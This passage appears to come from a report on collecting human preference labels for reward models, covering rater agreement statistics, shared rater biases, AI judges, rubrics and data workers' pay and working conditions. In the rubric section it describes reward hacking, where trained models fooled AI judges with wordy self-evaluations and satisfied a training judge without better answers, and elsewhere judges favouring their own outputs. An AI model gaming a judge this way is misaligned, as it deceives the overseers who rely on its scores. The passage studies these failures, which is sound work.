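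Some datasets report far higher agreement, usually as a kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. With two equally likely choices, the experts' 71.4% becomes (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.43. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, but they collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. This selection raises agreement by itself. If five people flip coins to choose between A and B, at least three of them always match, so keeping three matching answers would give perfect agreement on random choices. Nvidia's raters used a six-point scale, so the selection raises agreement less than in this example, but it still raises it. In HelpSteer2, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 when the team dropped outlying ratings and unreliable annotators. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports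 0.701 on a related measure and removed 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't reach a consensus. Anyone buying labels should ask what the agreement was before filtering.

### Averaging out careless errors

Suppose that one response in each pair really is better, and that each rater independently picks it 75% of the time. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%

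This is almost exactly Anthropic's 63%, so agreement that looks barely better than chance is compatible with raters who are right three times out of four. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 84%

A majority of five is right 90% of the time.

The summarisation study provides a rough check on this model. If two raters are each right 83% of the time, the model predicts that they will agree 72% of the time. A majority of three such raters should be right 92% of the time and should agree with a fourth person of the same skill 78% of the time. When Stiennon and colleagues combined three labels, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, close to the predicted 78%.

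A model can match expert labels more often than the experts match each other. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*, the experts agreed 71.4% of the time. By the same arithmetic, each was right about 83% of the time, so a model that always picked the better report would match one expert 83% of the time and a majority of three 92% of the time. The paper makes the common mistake of treating 71.4% as the practical upper limit for any model trained on the experts' labels, and concludes that its own model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. The remaining gap is at least 17 points, not 6. Even when experts disagree because of taste, 71.4% is too low a limit, because a model can side with the majority on every pair and individual experts don't.

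Buying three votes per pair still isn't always the best use of money. A label that is right 75% of the time carries at most 0.19 bits of information about which response is better, and the majority vote of three such labels carries at most 0.37. Three labels on three different pairs carry up to 0.57 bits in total. This favours one label per pair for training, provided that new pairs are easy to find and differ from the old ones. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair, but they also drew 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool to measure agreement. Several votes per pair are more useful for test data, because even a perfect reward model would score only 75% against single labels, and a team could easily mistake the raters' errors for the model's.

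### Errors that raters share

Voting works because careless raters make different mistakes. But suppose some tenants put their deadline on the second page, and a hurried rater picks the summary that omits it 70% of the time. A majority of three picks that summary 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84%. Extra votes here make the wrong label more likely, while the rising agreement makes the data look better.

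Hosking and colleagues measured an error of this kind. They used hidden instructions to make language models write either assertively or cautiously, then asked crowd workers to mark factual errors and other faults. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowd workers missed many factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive text. In cautious text, they marked more outputs as factually wrong than at baseline, although the researchers found fewer errors. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their marks aren't a neutral standard, but the cautious outputs were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

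In a separate experiment, one group of workers marked errors in 900 outputs and another gave each output an overall score. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source text lowered it much less, so a reward model trained on these scores would learn only a small penalty for them. Workers also tended to mark a response as factually wrong when it was merely irrelevant, probably because a poor first impression affected their other judgements.

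Overall scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, and Llama 2 13B, the only model in the comparison openly trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose outputs scored equally well. This is consistent with preference training rewarding confidence, though one model isn't enough to establish it. Bai and colleagues saw something similar at Anthropic, where crowd workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. They had told the workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking.

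Asking raters for their reasons may not expose these biases. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), only 5.9% of written justifications mentioned style, which the researchers took as a sign that their instructions to focus on substance had worked. The instructions may have worked, but a rater who believes a response because it sounds confident will give accuracy as the reason, not style.

Changing the raters' task is more promising than adding votes. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to write down what each summary meant before reading the original post. A rater who did this for the housing association might write "tenant wants boiler repaired", then read the original and notice that the summary had left out the refund request on page two. It would also help to make fact-checking a separate task and to give raters enough time, which depends partly on how they are paid.

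Surprising labels can be correct, though. On news articles, OpenAI's labelers preferred the first three sentences of the article to the professionally written highlights used as reference summaries. The researchers examined the 20 cases with the strongest preferences and found real faults in the highlights: 13 omitted a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article.

### Disagreement about taste

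If raters disagree because they want different things, none of their votes is a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judge each pair. In 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, raters preferred opposite responses and at least one of them had a strong preference.

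Those shares alone don't show that raters have different tastes, because four raters with identical tastes who were each right 75% of the time would still split on 68% of pairs. Reading the pairs gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues did this and judged that length played a part in 38% of the splits in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting and unclear requests were also common, while plain errors played a part in 14% of the splits in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They concluded that most disagreement reflects individual preference.

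That conclusion is probably too strong. They inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters, and nearly any two responses differ in length. The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also suggests that much disagreement is instability, since the same people changed sides on about a third of pairs within three days. The test had only ten participants, so the true rate could be quite different. But any team can easily repeat some comparisons to distinguish stable preferences from instability. A staff member who likes short summaries will mostly choose them again, while a careless rater will often switch.

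Disagreement can also mean that two responses are equally good. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) built four training sets of 2,000 pairs from OpenAI's summary comparisons. One set had the pairs with the highest agreement, one had those with the lowest, one had a representative spread of agreement levels, and one was a random sample. The reward model trained on the representative spread predicted held-out choices best, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement pairs did clearly worst. High-agreement pairs tend to be easy, so a model may learn little from them about close calls.

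But the most accurate model wasn't best on every quality. Gooding and Mansoor compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of another set of summaries. For factual consistency, the correlation was 0.75 for the model trained on high-agreement pairs and 0.35 for the one trained on the spread. For relevance, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.74 respectively. Selecting data to improve accuracy may therefore also change which qualities the reward model's scores reflect, so a team should check the important qualities separately.

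### Keeping the spread of opinion

Standard reward models mostly don't show where raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap between a model's scores for two responses could identify the pairs on which raters had strongly split. They measured how often a model ranked a random split pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair, where guessing would score 0.5. Bradley-Terry models scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, and training on every vote instead of the majority verdict didn't help.

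Their alternative predicts a mean and a spread for each response. Two responses can then have different means but overlapping spreads, which indicates that some raters would choose the lower-scoring one. This raised the detection scores to 0.62 and 0.58 without changing how accurately the model predicted preferences. A version that predicted the whole distribution of HelpSteer2's five-point ratings reached 0.65. A team that used these models to screen out divisive pairs would still make many mistakes.

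Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use several reward functions instead of one. Suppose 60% of staff prefer terse summaries and 40% prefer detailed ones. A single reward function has to rank one style above the other, and strong optimisation then gives everyone the same style. In an ensemble of five equally weighted functions, three could prefer the terse summary and two the detailed one. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the share of functions that prefer A equals the share of people who do. Its error is

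average over pairs of (share of functions preferring A − share of people preferring A)²

A small ensemble can be enough. Suppose k people are drawn at random and each is given a reward function that reproduces their choices. If a fraction p of the population prefers A, the ensemble's expected squared error on that pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). With 25 functions it is at most 0.01, a typical gap of ten percentage points. This proves that such an ensemble exists, but nobody observes each person's complete reward function. Halpern and colleagues show that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, so their practical method adds reward models one at a time, each trained on the remaining error. The resulting ensembles matched the raters' splits better than the best possible single ranking.

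Each reward function then trains its own policy. A service can show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or sample among the policies in proportion to their weights. But the method can't identify groups of people. If half the staff want short summaries and half want formal ones, we can't tell from the vote shares whether these are the same half. The method also reproduces shared mistakes as well as preferences. If 70% of raters overlook the deadline, functions with 70% of the weight in a calibrated ensemble will also fail to account for it.

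### Crowd workers, experts and users

Crowd workers are easy to recruit in large numbers, and Bai and colleagues deliberately traded careful validation for volume and variety. That seems reasonable for casual conversation, where an ordinary reader's reaction is part of what the developer wants, but it suits technical answers less well. Gooding and Mansoor cite earlier research in which crowd workers' ratings of summaries did not correlate with experts' ratings.

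For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues required raters to have relevant degrees for science questions, work experience for code, and fluency for non-English tasks. Raters could search the internet but couldn't use language models, and they had to justify each choice in one or two sentences. Reward models trained on the data beat earlier ones by about ten points on two benchmarks. The new dataset was larger and covered harder tasks, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. MultiPref allows a better comparison because two people with graduate degrees in the subject and two ordinary crowd workers judged each pair of responses, as *ResponseRank* (2025) describes.

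Ratings can reflect the habits of both the experts and the companies that manage them. In HelpSteer3, raters from one supplier mostly chose "better" or "much better", while those from another mostly chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest the suppliers may have trained people differently, although the second supplier's prompts may also have been easier.

Unlike either group, users know what they meant. For the housing association, the staff who answer the letters are the obvious raters. They should judge a summary after handling the case, because they can't know until then whether it left out something they needed. On a medical or legal question, however, the user is often the person least able to spot a mistake, so expert checking still matters.

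### Which prompts and responses to compare

Prompts should come from the work the policy will do. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from customers, removed near-duplicates and used at most 200 from any one customer, so that a few heavy users couldn't dominate. A housing association that sampled letters at random would get many about boilers and few with legal deadlines, so it should add more letters with deadlines.

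Some prompts are also more informative than others. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) sample several responses to a prompt, use a reward model to estimate the probability that each response would beat each of the others, and calculate the variance of those probabilities. The variance is 0.16 if one response in every pair would win 90% of the time, and 0.0025 if it would win only 55% of the time. They prove that the DPO update from a prompt can be no larger than a constant times the cube root of this variance. With the same constant, the limit is four times as high in the first case as in the second. In one experiment, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance beat training on the full UltraFeedback dataset.

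Guo and colleagues call UltraFeedback's labels human, but Wang and colleagues say that GPT-4 produced them, so the result may not hold for human labels. The method can also overlook prompts on which the reward model needs human labels. For example, if the model doesn't detect a missing deadline, it will give the summaries similar scores, and the method will rank the prompt as uninformative.

The comparisons should include responses like those that optimisation will produce. Stiennon and colleagues compared outputs from supervised models, best-of-n and RL policies, and retrained the reward model on all the labels each time they collected more. They also kept asking labelers to compare the supervised model's summaries with the reference summaries, to check that the labelers' standards weren't drifting. Bai and colleagues updated their policies about once a week and collected comparisons of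 the new outputs. These outputs included many more high-quality responses than the first models' outputs had.

The safety data collected by Bai and colleagues shows how a choice of response pairs can go wrong. They asked crowd workers to provoke harmful responses and continue each conversation with the more harmful one. This made bad behaviour easier to explore but left few examples of good replies to dangerous requests. They advise others to have people continue with the better response.

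### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that reads the prompt, the responses and instructions, and gives a verdict. It is much cheaper than a person. At the token price assumed earlier, a judgement with 1,500 tokens of input costs 0.3 cents, or 0.6 cents if the team repeats it with the responses in the opposite order. A person who earns $20 an hour and spends three minutes on a letter costs $1, about 170 times as much as the repeated AI judgement.

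AI judges agree with individual people about as often as people agree with each other. In *HREF*, a GPT-4 Turbo judge agreed with annotators 64.8% of the time, or 66.4% when it also saw a human-written answer, while annotators agreed with each other 67.0% of the time. In *TaP*, people agreed with AI judges about 80% of the time, and at most 90%. *RMB* also reports high agreement, but it tested judges only on pairs where three annotators all agreed, which removes the hardest cases.

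*TaP* also found that AI judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. But if three judges make identical mistakes, using all three is no better than using one. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 prefers its own responses and those of models trained to resemble it.

Combining people and AI may work better than either alone. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an AI judge labelled comparisons using human guidance and similar examples that people had verified. Its labels matched human-verified labels more often than those of an unaided AI judge or of people working without the AI. This test can't detect mistakes in the verified labels, which the judge would learn to copy.

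An AI judge can confidently prefer one response even when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's split pairs and 73.1% of its agreed ones. The difference was larger in HelpSteer2, where it picked a winner in 57.3% of split pairs and 64.6% of agreed ones. Where people were divided, the judge usually preferred complying with a request to refusing it, and answering every interpretation of an unclear question to asking which one the user meant. A team that relies on AI labels should therefore have people check a random sample of the confident verdicts, not only the pairs on which the AI is unsure.

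### Rubrics

A rubric for the tenant's letter might award points for mentioning the boiler, the missed visits, the refund request and the fourteen-day deadline, and deduct points for adding anything that isn't in the letter. The weighted total of the AI judge's marks becomes the reward. People can read a rubric and argue about it, which they can't do with a reward model's weights. They can also learn rubrics from comparisons. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* trains a model to write rubrics that favour the reports experts preferred.

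This moves label error to a new place. If nobody thinks to include the deadline, no amount of accurate marking will reward it. The judge can also mark the items wrongly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

Repeated marking averages out the noise but not the bias, just as it does when human raters share a bias. The bias can favour long answers, flattery, or claims in a response about its own quality. Training then increases whichever part of the score is easiest to raise. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites an earlier case in which models fooled the judge by adding wordy evaluations of their own answers.

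Two papers propose remedies. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step so that the policy can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. In its experiments on medical and scientific questions, ordinary rubric training taught models to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers, according to a stronger AI judge. Dropping 30 to 50% of the criteria worked best, raising the stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. This narrowed the gap between the two judges but didn't close it. The stronger judge may also share biases with the training judge, in which case it would score answers that exploit those biases as improvements.

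## Pay, time limits and outsourcing in feedback work

Large AI developers often buy human judgements from other companies instead of employing raters themselves, and time limits and pay rules in that market can discourage careful work. A team can therefore get hurried answers even when it asks the right question of the right kind of rater. Surveys and interviews show that working conditions are often bad, but not how much they harm the reward model. Simple arithmetic suggests which conditions matter most.

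### From the laboratory to the rater

Google buys ratings of its Gemini models from GlobalLogic, a services company owned by Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some of the raters directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. So a rater may work on a Google product and have to meet GlobalLogic's targets, but be paid by a staffing firm.

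Other vendors recruit online. Scale AI, which Meta partly owns, runs a platform called Outlier, where specialists take tasks as contractors. Mercor and Surge AI also supply qualified people to AI laboratories. Bianet, a Turkish news site, reports that Mercor's annualised gross revenue reached about $2 billion by June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier. Nobody has a reliable count of the workers. AWU-CWA and TechEquity estimate that tens of thousands of people train the main AI models, while a lawyer for gig workers says in Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers* that hundreds of thousands do similar work.

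Each party sees only part of the process. The laboratory gets the labels, and perhaps the time each one took, but it can't easily tell what the rater would have chosen with five more minutes. The vendor knows which raters are fast and which pass its tests, but it usually can't find out whether a label improved the reward model. The rater sees a prompt and some responses, often without knowing who the client is.

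Vendors have a reason to compete on speed, because a buyer can compare prices and delivery times immediately but may not notice bad labels until it has trained a model on them. One rater at Digitive, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, recalled a manager warning staff to get their times down or lose their jobs, because "we don't have this project yet".

### Who has studied the raters

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They recruited through social media and worker networks, so the sample probably overrepresents workers with complaints. The respondents worked for 28 vendors and included content writers and safety evaluators, so many may never have compared two chatbot answers.

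Some of the headline figures also need careful reading. The report counts 87% of workers as regularly getting tasks without adequate training, but this includes everyone who didn't answer "never". In the detailed answers, 46% said it happened at least several times a week, and another 37% said it happened at least once a month.

For the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 data workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany studied their own workplaces and published the results as reports, films and comics. Insiders can describe practices that outside researchers would not think to ask about, but 19 inquiries can't show how common those practices are. An interview study that appeared in Mint in August 2026, before its fieldwork was finished, has the same limitation. It had covered ten workers in China and Australia, most of whom did general tasks such as drawing boxes around objects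 in images.

### Time limits and unpaid overruns

In the US survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. A Telus rater described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours. If the check took ten minutes, Telus still paid for five. At $14 an hour, the top of the range another Telus rater gave, a rater who takes twice the allotted time earns $7 an hour.

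Some contractors get no pay for a task if they exceed its time limit. A former Outlier worker said this happened when tasks expired after a fixed time, such as an hour. A communications specialist told Bianet that her client sharply cut the time for each task and then didn't pay her for assignments that ran over. Limits were already tight for raters of Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, who sometimes had as little as three minutes per response, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

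A rater who runs out of time has to judge by what they can notice quickly. Someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through only 360 words of a 700-word complaint letter in ninety seconds, so they never reach a refund request on the second page. The resulting labelling errors occur mainly on long or difficult letters.

Time limits also change which letters get labels. About a third of the survey's respondents said they skipped or escalated tasks every week because they had too little time. If nobody labels the skipped letters later, the reward model is trained on few long ones and must extrapolate to score their summaries. This adds fitting error on long letters, where hurried labels are also least reliable.

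### Pay by the task

The survey's median wage was $15 an hour, but pay varies widely around the world. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, describes a Venezuelan in Colombia who earned between 5 and 25 US cents per task. Outlier advertised $30 to $50 an hour for experts in subjects such as biology.

Paying by the task rewards speed even without a timer. Paying only for accepted tasks, which interviewees in Mint described as common on Chinese platforms, also gives raters a reason to guess what the checker wants. A rater who prefers the longer summary may choose the shorter one if checkers tend to reject longer ones. Raters will then agree more often, but their labels will contain less information about what different readers want.

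Paying workers only when they succeed can distort a dataset in a similar way. One Outlier project gave workers two hours to provoke a bad response from an AI model and paid nothing if they failed. The safest plan for a worker is to repeat an attack that has worked before, so the data may cover familiar faults many times and miss unusual ones.

Scale AI told AFP that it states its pay bands clearly and that its hourly rates match or beat the minimum wage wherever it operates. That is hard to reconcile with the same article's claim that Remotasks, another Scale platform, paid about one cent for tasks that could take hours. Part of the dispute may be about which hours count. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which workers in the Global South spent 22.7 hours a week on a platform, 7.8 of them unpaid. At that ratio, $15 per paid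 hour works out to about $10 per hour worked. In the US survey, two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time.

### Training, metrics and sudden loss of work

A quarter of the survey's respondents got no pay for training, and 53% got none for qualification tests. One rater said the employer "suggested" training instead of requiring it, to avoid paying for it. Only 15% called their training highly effective. A fact checker in Florida described instructions that went through three or four revisions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. Raters working under the first and third versions may apply different definitions of "better", and nobody can separate their labels later unless the dataset records which version each rater had.

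Unclear metrics make these mistakes harder to correct. Only 14% of respondents said the standards for keeping their job were completely clear. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said raters had to be 97% accurate, using guidelines that didn't cover many of the responses they saw. If "accurate" meant matching another rater's choice, a rater could reach that target only on very easy items or by learning to predict the checker, since people agree on about 70 to 80% of ordinary preference comparisons.

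Appeals don't always help. A former Outlier worker with business expertise had answers marked down by a reviewer who had none. Managers then advised submitting more good work to raise the average, because an appeal took too much effort. Some workers interviewed in Mint didn't know whether people or AI systems assessed their work. Raters who don't learn why a task failed will probably repeat the mistake or stop doing something they had done correctly.

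Many raters also leave, or lose their work, before they have much experience. Median tenure in the survey was one year. Nearly a third of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those went unpaid during the suspension. On the project Bianet described, the workforce tripled and tasks disappeared within seconds. The specialist's paid work fell from twenty hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks. Mophat Okinyi, a researcher with the Data Workers' Inquiry, describes how Remotasks closed thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024.

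More than 200 contractors working on Google's AI products say they lost their jobs without warning in August 2025, as HR Grapevine's *Google AI contractors fired amid work conditions dispute* (2025) reports. Workers allege that the dismissals were part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions.

High turnover means more labels come from people still learning the task. It can also spoil comparisons over time. If a vendor replaces half its raters between testing an old policy and a new one, a higher score may come from a better policy or from more generous raters. Having both groups judge some of the same responses would show whether the new raters are more generous.

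### Judging without the expertise or the purpose

In December 2024, Google reportedly changed its rules for GlobalLogic's raters. Raters had been instructed to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, such as in coding or mathematics, but now had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked the knowledge. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* quotes a contractor who objected that skipping had sent the prompt "to someone with more expertise". Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* includes Google's response that its raters do a wide range of tasks across many products.

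The new rule has some merit. Someone who knows nothing about a rare disease can still judge whether an answer about it is clear, and the developer can use that judgement if it stores clarity separately from accuracy. If both go into a single preference, a fluent answer that recommends the wrong treatment may beat a clumsy but correct one. The rater's note is useful only if somebody reads it before training the reward model.

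Even a well-qualified rater may not know what a label is for. One worker on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk had labelled satellite images without knowing how anyone would use them. Clients sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, such as unreleased products or personal data. But if the housing association's raters don't know that staff will act on the summaries without opening the letters, they might reasonably prefer a short summary that tells staff which letter to open. Telling the raters the purpose in one sentence would change their choice and reveal very little.

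Raters also have difficulty asking for clarification. On the project Bianet described, team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks, and some put "No DMs!" on their profiles. Fortune (2025) reported that a labour complaint in February 2025 alleged that GlobalLogic had restricted workers' online discussions after an employee circulated a union survey on pay. Confidentiality rules and restrictions like these leave raters to settle unclear cases alone. Disagreements caused by different guesses about the instructions can then look like differences in taste.

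### Labels written by AI

A rater with five minutes to answer a difficult question can save time by asking a chatbot, and some raters may have been told to do so. Andrew Lauzon, who rated Google's AI products for GlobalLogic, told the media organisation More Perfect Union that supervisors discouraged long independent research and said to "just ask Gemini". His account doesn't show how common the practice was. If a rater uses Gemini to check Gemini's answer, a mistake that Gemini makes consistently will pass as correct, and the reward model will learn to favour it.

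Verdicts that workers copy from an AI may be no worse than hurried human ones, since AI judges agree with individual people about as often as people agree with each other. But the buyer thinks it has an independent human opinion. It may pay a dollar for a judgement that costs less than a cent to generate, then use that judgement to test whether its own AI judge agrees with people.

AI copying can also make a dataset look better. Suppose that raters are each right 75% of the time and agree with one another 62.5% of the time. Now 40% of them start copying the same AI judge, which is also right 75% of the time but makes its mistakes independently of the people. Two randomly chosen raters are both copiers 16% of the time, and then they always agree:

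0.16 × 100% + 0.84 × 62.5% = 68.5%

Agreement has risen by six points, and no individual label is any more likely to be correct.

Banning annotators from using language models, as Nvidia did for HelpSteer3, is sensible but hard to enforce when they work at home. Removing the time pressure would remove much of the reason to cheat.

### How bad conditions reach the reward model

None of these surveys, interviews or news reports tested the labels people produced or a reward model trained on them. UCLA Anderson Review quotes a letter in which US legislators wrote that data workers' conditions put the quality of AI systems at risk, but the legislators did not measure this effect. The contrast between HelpSteer3's two suppliers is only a hint that the choice of vendor affects labels.

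Different bad conditions should have very different effects. Take a rater who clicks at random, and suppose such clicks make up 20% of the labels. If honest raters prefer summary A to summary B 88% of the time, the share of labels for A becomes:

0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 50% = 80%

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, random clicking reduces the difference between the two scores from 2 to about 1.4. The better summary still scores higher, so the model doesn't learn to prefer bad summaries. But the team needs roughly 50% more comparisons to rank close pairs equally well, and it may need a lower KL weight to get the same change in the policy.

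Time pressure can teach a reward model to rank an incomplete summary above a complete one. Suppose raters who finish the tenant's letter choose the complete summary 90% of the time, while hurried raters who stop at the first page choose it only 30% of the time. If half the labels come from hurried raters, the complete summary still wins 60% of the comparisons. If three-quarters do, it wins only 45%. The ranking reverses once more than two-thirds of the labels come from hurried raters.

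A team that buys labels can test for this quite cheaply. It could take 1,000 pairs of summaries and randomly assign some raters a limit of five minutes and others a limit of fifteen, paying both groups in full for their time. Specialists would supply the reference answers. At $20 an hour, the raters would cost about $6,700, plus the specialists' time. The test would probably detect a difference of five percentage points in accuracy, such as 75% versus 80%. A separate test on long letters would be even more useful, because an average over all letters could hide a large effect on the few with a deadline on page two.

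### What quality controls catch

Screening applicants is the first safeguard against poor feedback. Mercor has applicants talk to an AI avatar, which assesses what they say and how they say it, and the company claims to accept only 1 to 2% of them. A low acceptance rate doesn't show that the right people got in, and applicants with doctorates told one another online that they could see no pattern in the results. Even a good interview measures what people can do when they have time and can concentrate, so it is a weak guide to how well they will work at night under a time limit.

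Vendors can also mix in test items with known answers. Telus, for example, gives its raters weekly quality-control tasks. If a weekly test had ten two-choice items and a pass mark of eight, someone who clicked at random would pass in about 5% of weeks, so the test would remove most spammers quickly. But a rater who was careful on 80% of items, got 95% of those right, and clicked at random on the rest would still pass in about 85% of weeks. More test items would help, but items with a single clear answer are usually easy. They won't detect a rater who fails only on long letters, and someone who pastes them into a good chatbot will probably pass.

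Double marking can reveal both careless raters and confusing instructions, but it penalises careful raters when most of their colleagues are in a hurry. On letters with a late deadline, two of the hurried raters described above agree with each other 58% of the time. Someone who always picks the complete summary agrees with a hurried partner only 30% of the time, so a vendor that suspends people for low agreement would remove its best rater.

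Audits can catch shared errors if the auditor has more time and knowledge than the rater did, but they are expensive, and small ones can miss rare faults. If a fault affects 2% of labels, an audit of 50 randomly chosen labels has a 36% chance of missing it. The housing association should audit letters with deadlines separately, because a random sample may contain too few of them.

None of these checks gives a rater more time. A buyer can provide it in the contract by paying for reasonable overruns and letting people skip tasks without losing money. The contract can also ask the vendor to record the time spent and the version of the instructions. At $20 an hour, 20,000 five-minute comparisons cost the same as 10,000 ten-minute ones. If five minutes isn't enough for a rater to reach the deadline, the smaller dataset is the better purchase.

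### Labour law in late 2026

Much of the litigation in the United States is about whether platform workers are really employees. US independent contractors have no right to a minimum wage or overtime pay under employment law. According to Bianet, Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over misclassification, unpaid queue time, screen monitoring and harm from disturbing content. Scale had declined to discuss pending cases with AFP, but said it warned workers about sensitive material, let them stop a task at any time and offered mental-health support. Surge AI faces class-action claims of wage theft and misclassification. Several suits against Mercor concern a security breach that exposed recorded interviews and screenshots of workers' computers.

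Employee status wouldn't necessarily produce better labels. About four-fifths of the people in the US survey were already employees, and the part-time employees earned a median of $14.60 an hour, compared with $20.50 for the contractors. Many of the complaints about five-minute limits came from people who worked for staffing firms. Lawsuits over employment status can secure a minimum wage, but they don't oblige a client to allow enough time for accurate work.

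The European Union's Platform Work Directive goes further because it also regulates software that assigns and assesses work. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, workers have the right to be informed about these systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their conditions. These rights could help a rater who is suspended without being given a reason. The directive also presumes that workers are employees where a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that, for contracts already in force, this presumption applies only from 2 December 2026.

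That was also the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law, and most missed it. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia were on time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), a Hungarian news report based on a count by EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) counted eight countries, including Germany, that hadn't published a draft. The European Commission can now open proceedings against the late states, and those proceedings may end in fines. But the directive protects people who work in the EU, so it will do little for raters in Nairobi or Texas.

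An international treaty could eventually cover these raters. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, adopted Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, as Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work* reported. The convention covers both employees and the self-employed, and Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the jobs it addresses. Raters can rely on it only after their country has ratified it and put it into national law.

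## Who writes the instructions and whose preferences are counted

Developers define what makes one answer better than another in a rating guideline, which tells raters what qualities to look for and which take priority when they conflict. Which answers the reward model scores highly depends on this guideline, on who the raters are and on how the developer combines their votes. A poor choice on any of these can cause label error that careful rating won't remove.

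### One comparison, two guidelines

Suppose the tenant's letter is undated, so nobody can tell when her fourteen days run out. Summaries A and B both mention the boiler and the refund. A also gives an ombudsman deadline of 17 March, a date the model has guessed, while B leaves out the deadline and contains no errors. Two reasonable guidelines would lead to different choices here. A rater should choose A if the guideline puts helpfulness first, because A warns staff to act quickly, but B if it puts truthfulness first, because staff might rely on the invented date.

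OpenAI used both orderings for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because those mattered most to the researchers. Putting harmlessness first in training would have meant deciding which requests the model should refuse, and the researchers left that for later. A reward model trained on the helpfulness-first labels could learn to prefer summary A, and the final evaluators would then mark the policy down for writing it.

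Under an exception in the evaluation guideline, labelers were to choose the more helpful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a high-stakes domain such as legal advice. For the two summaries, a labeler would have to decide whether one wrong date is a slight error and whether a complaint to an ombudsman is high stakes, and two careful people could easily disagree.

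A clear instruction can also lead to bad answers. OpenAI told labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instruction was partly responsible. If so, the labelers followed the instruction correctly, and measuring their agreement would not have revealed the problem.

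### Public principles and private manuals

The InstructGPT researchers wrote the labelers' instructions, revised them during the project, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also chose labelers partly by how well the labelers' rankings agreed with their own. They acknowledge that this aligned the model with their own preferences as well as the labelers'.

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish the principles behind their models' behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how it writes its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes, dozens of employees have contributed text, and people from several departments approve the final version. Some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI writes the spec mainly for people to read,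 and usually describes behaviour it expects its models to reach within three months.

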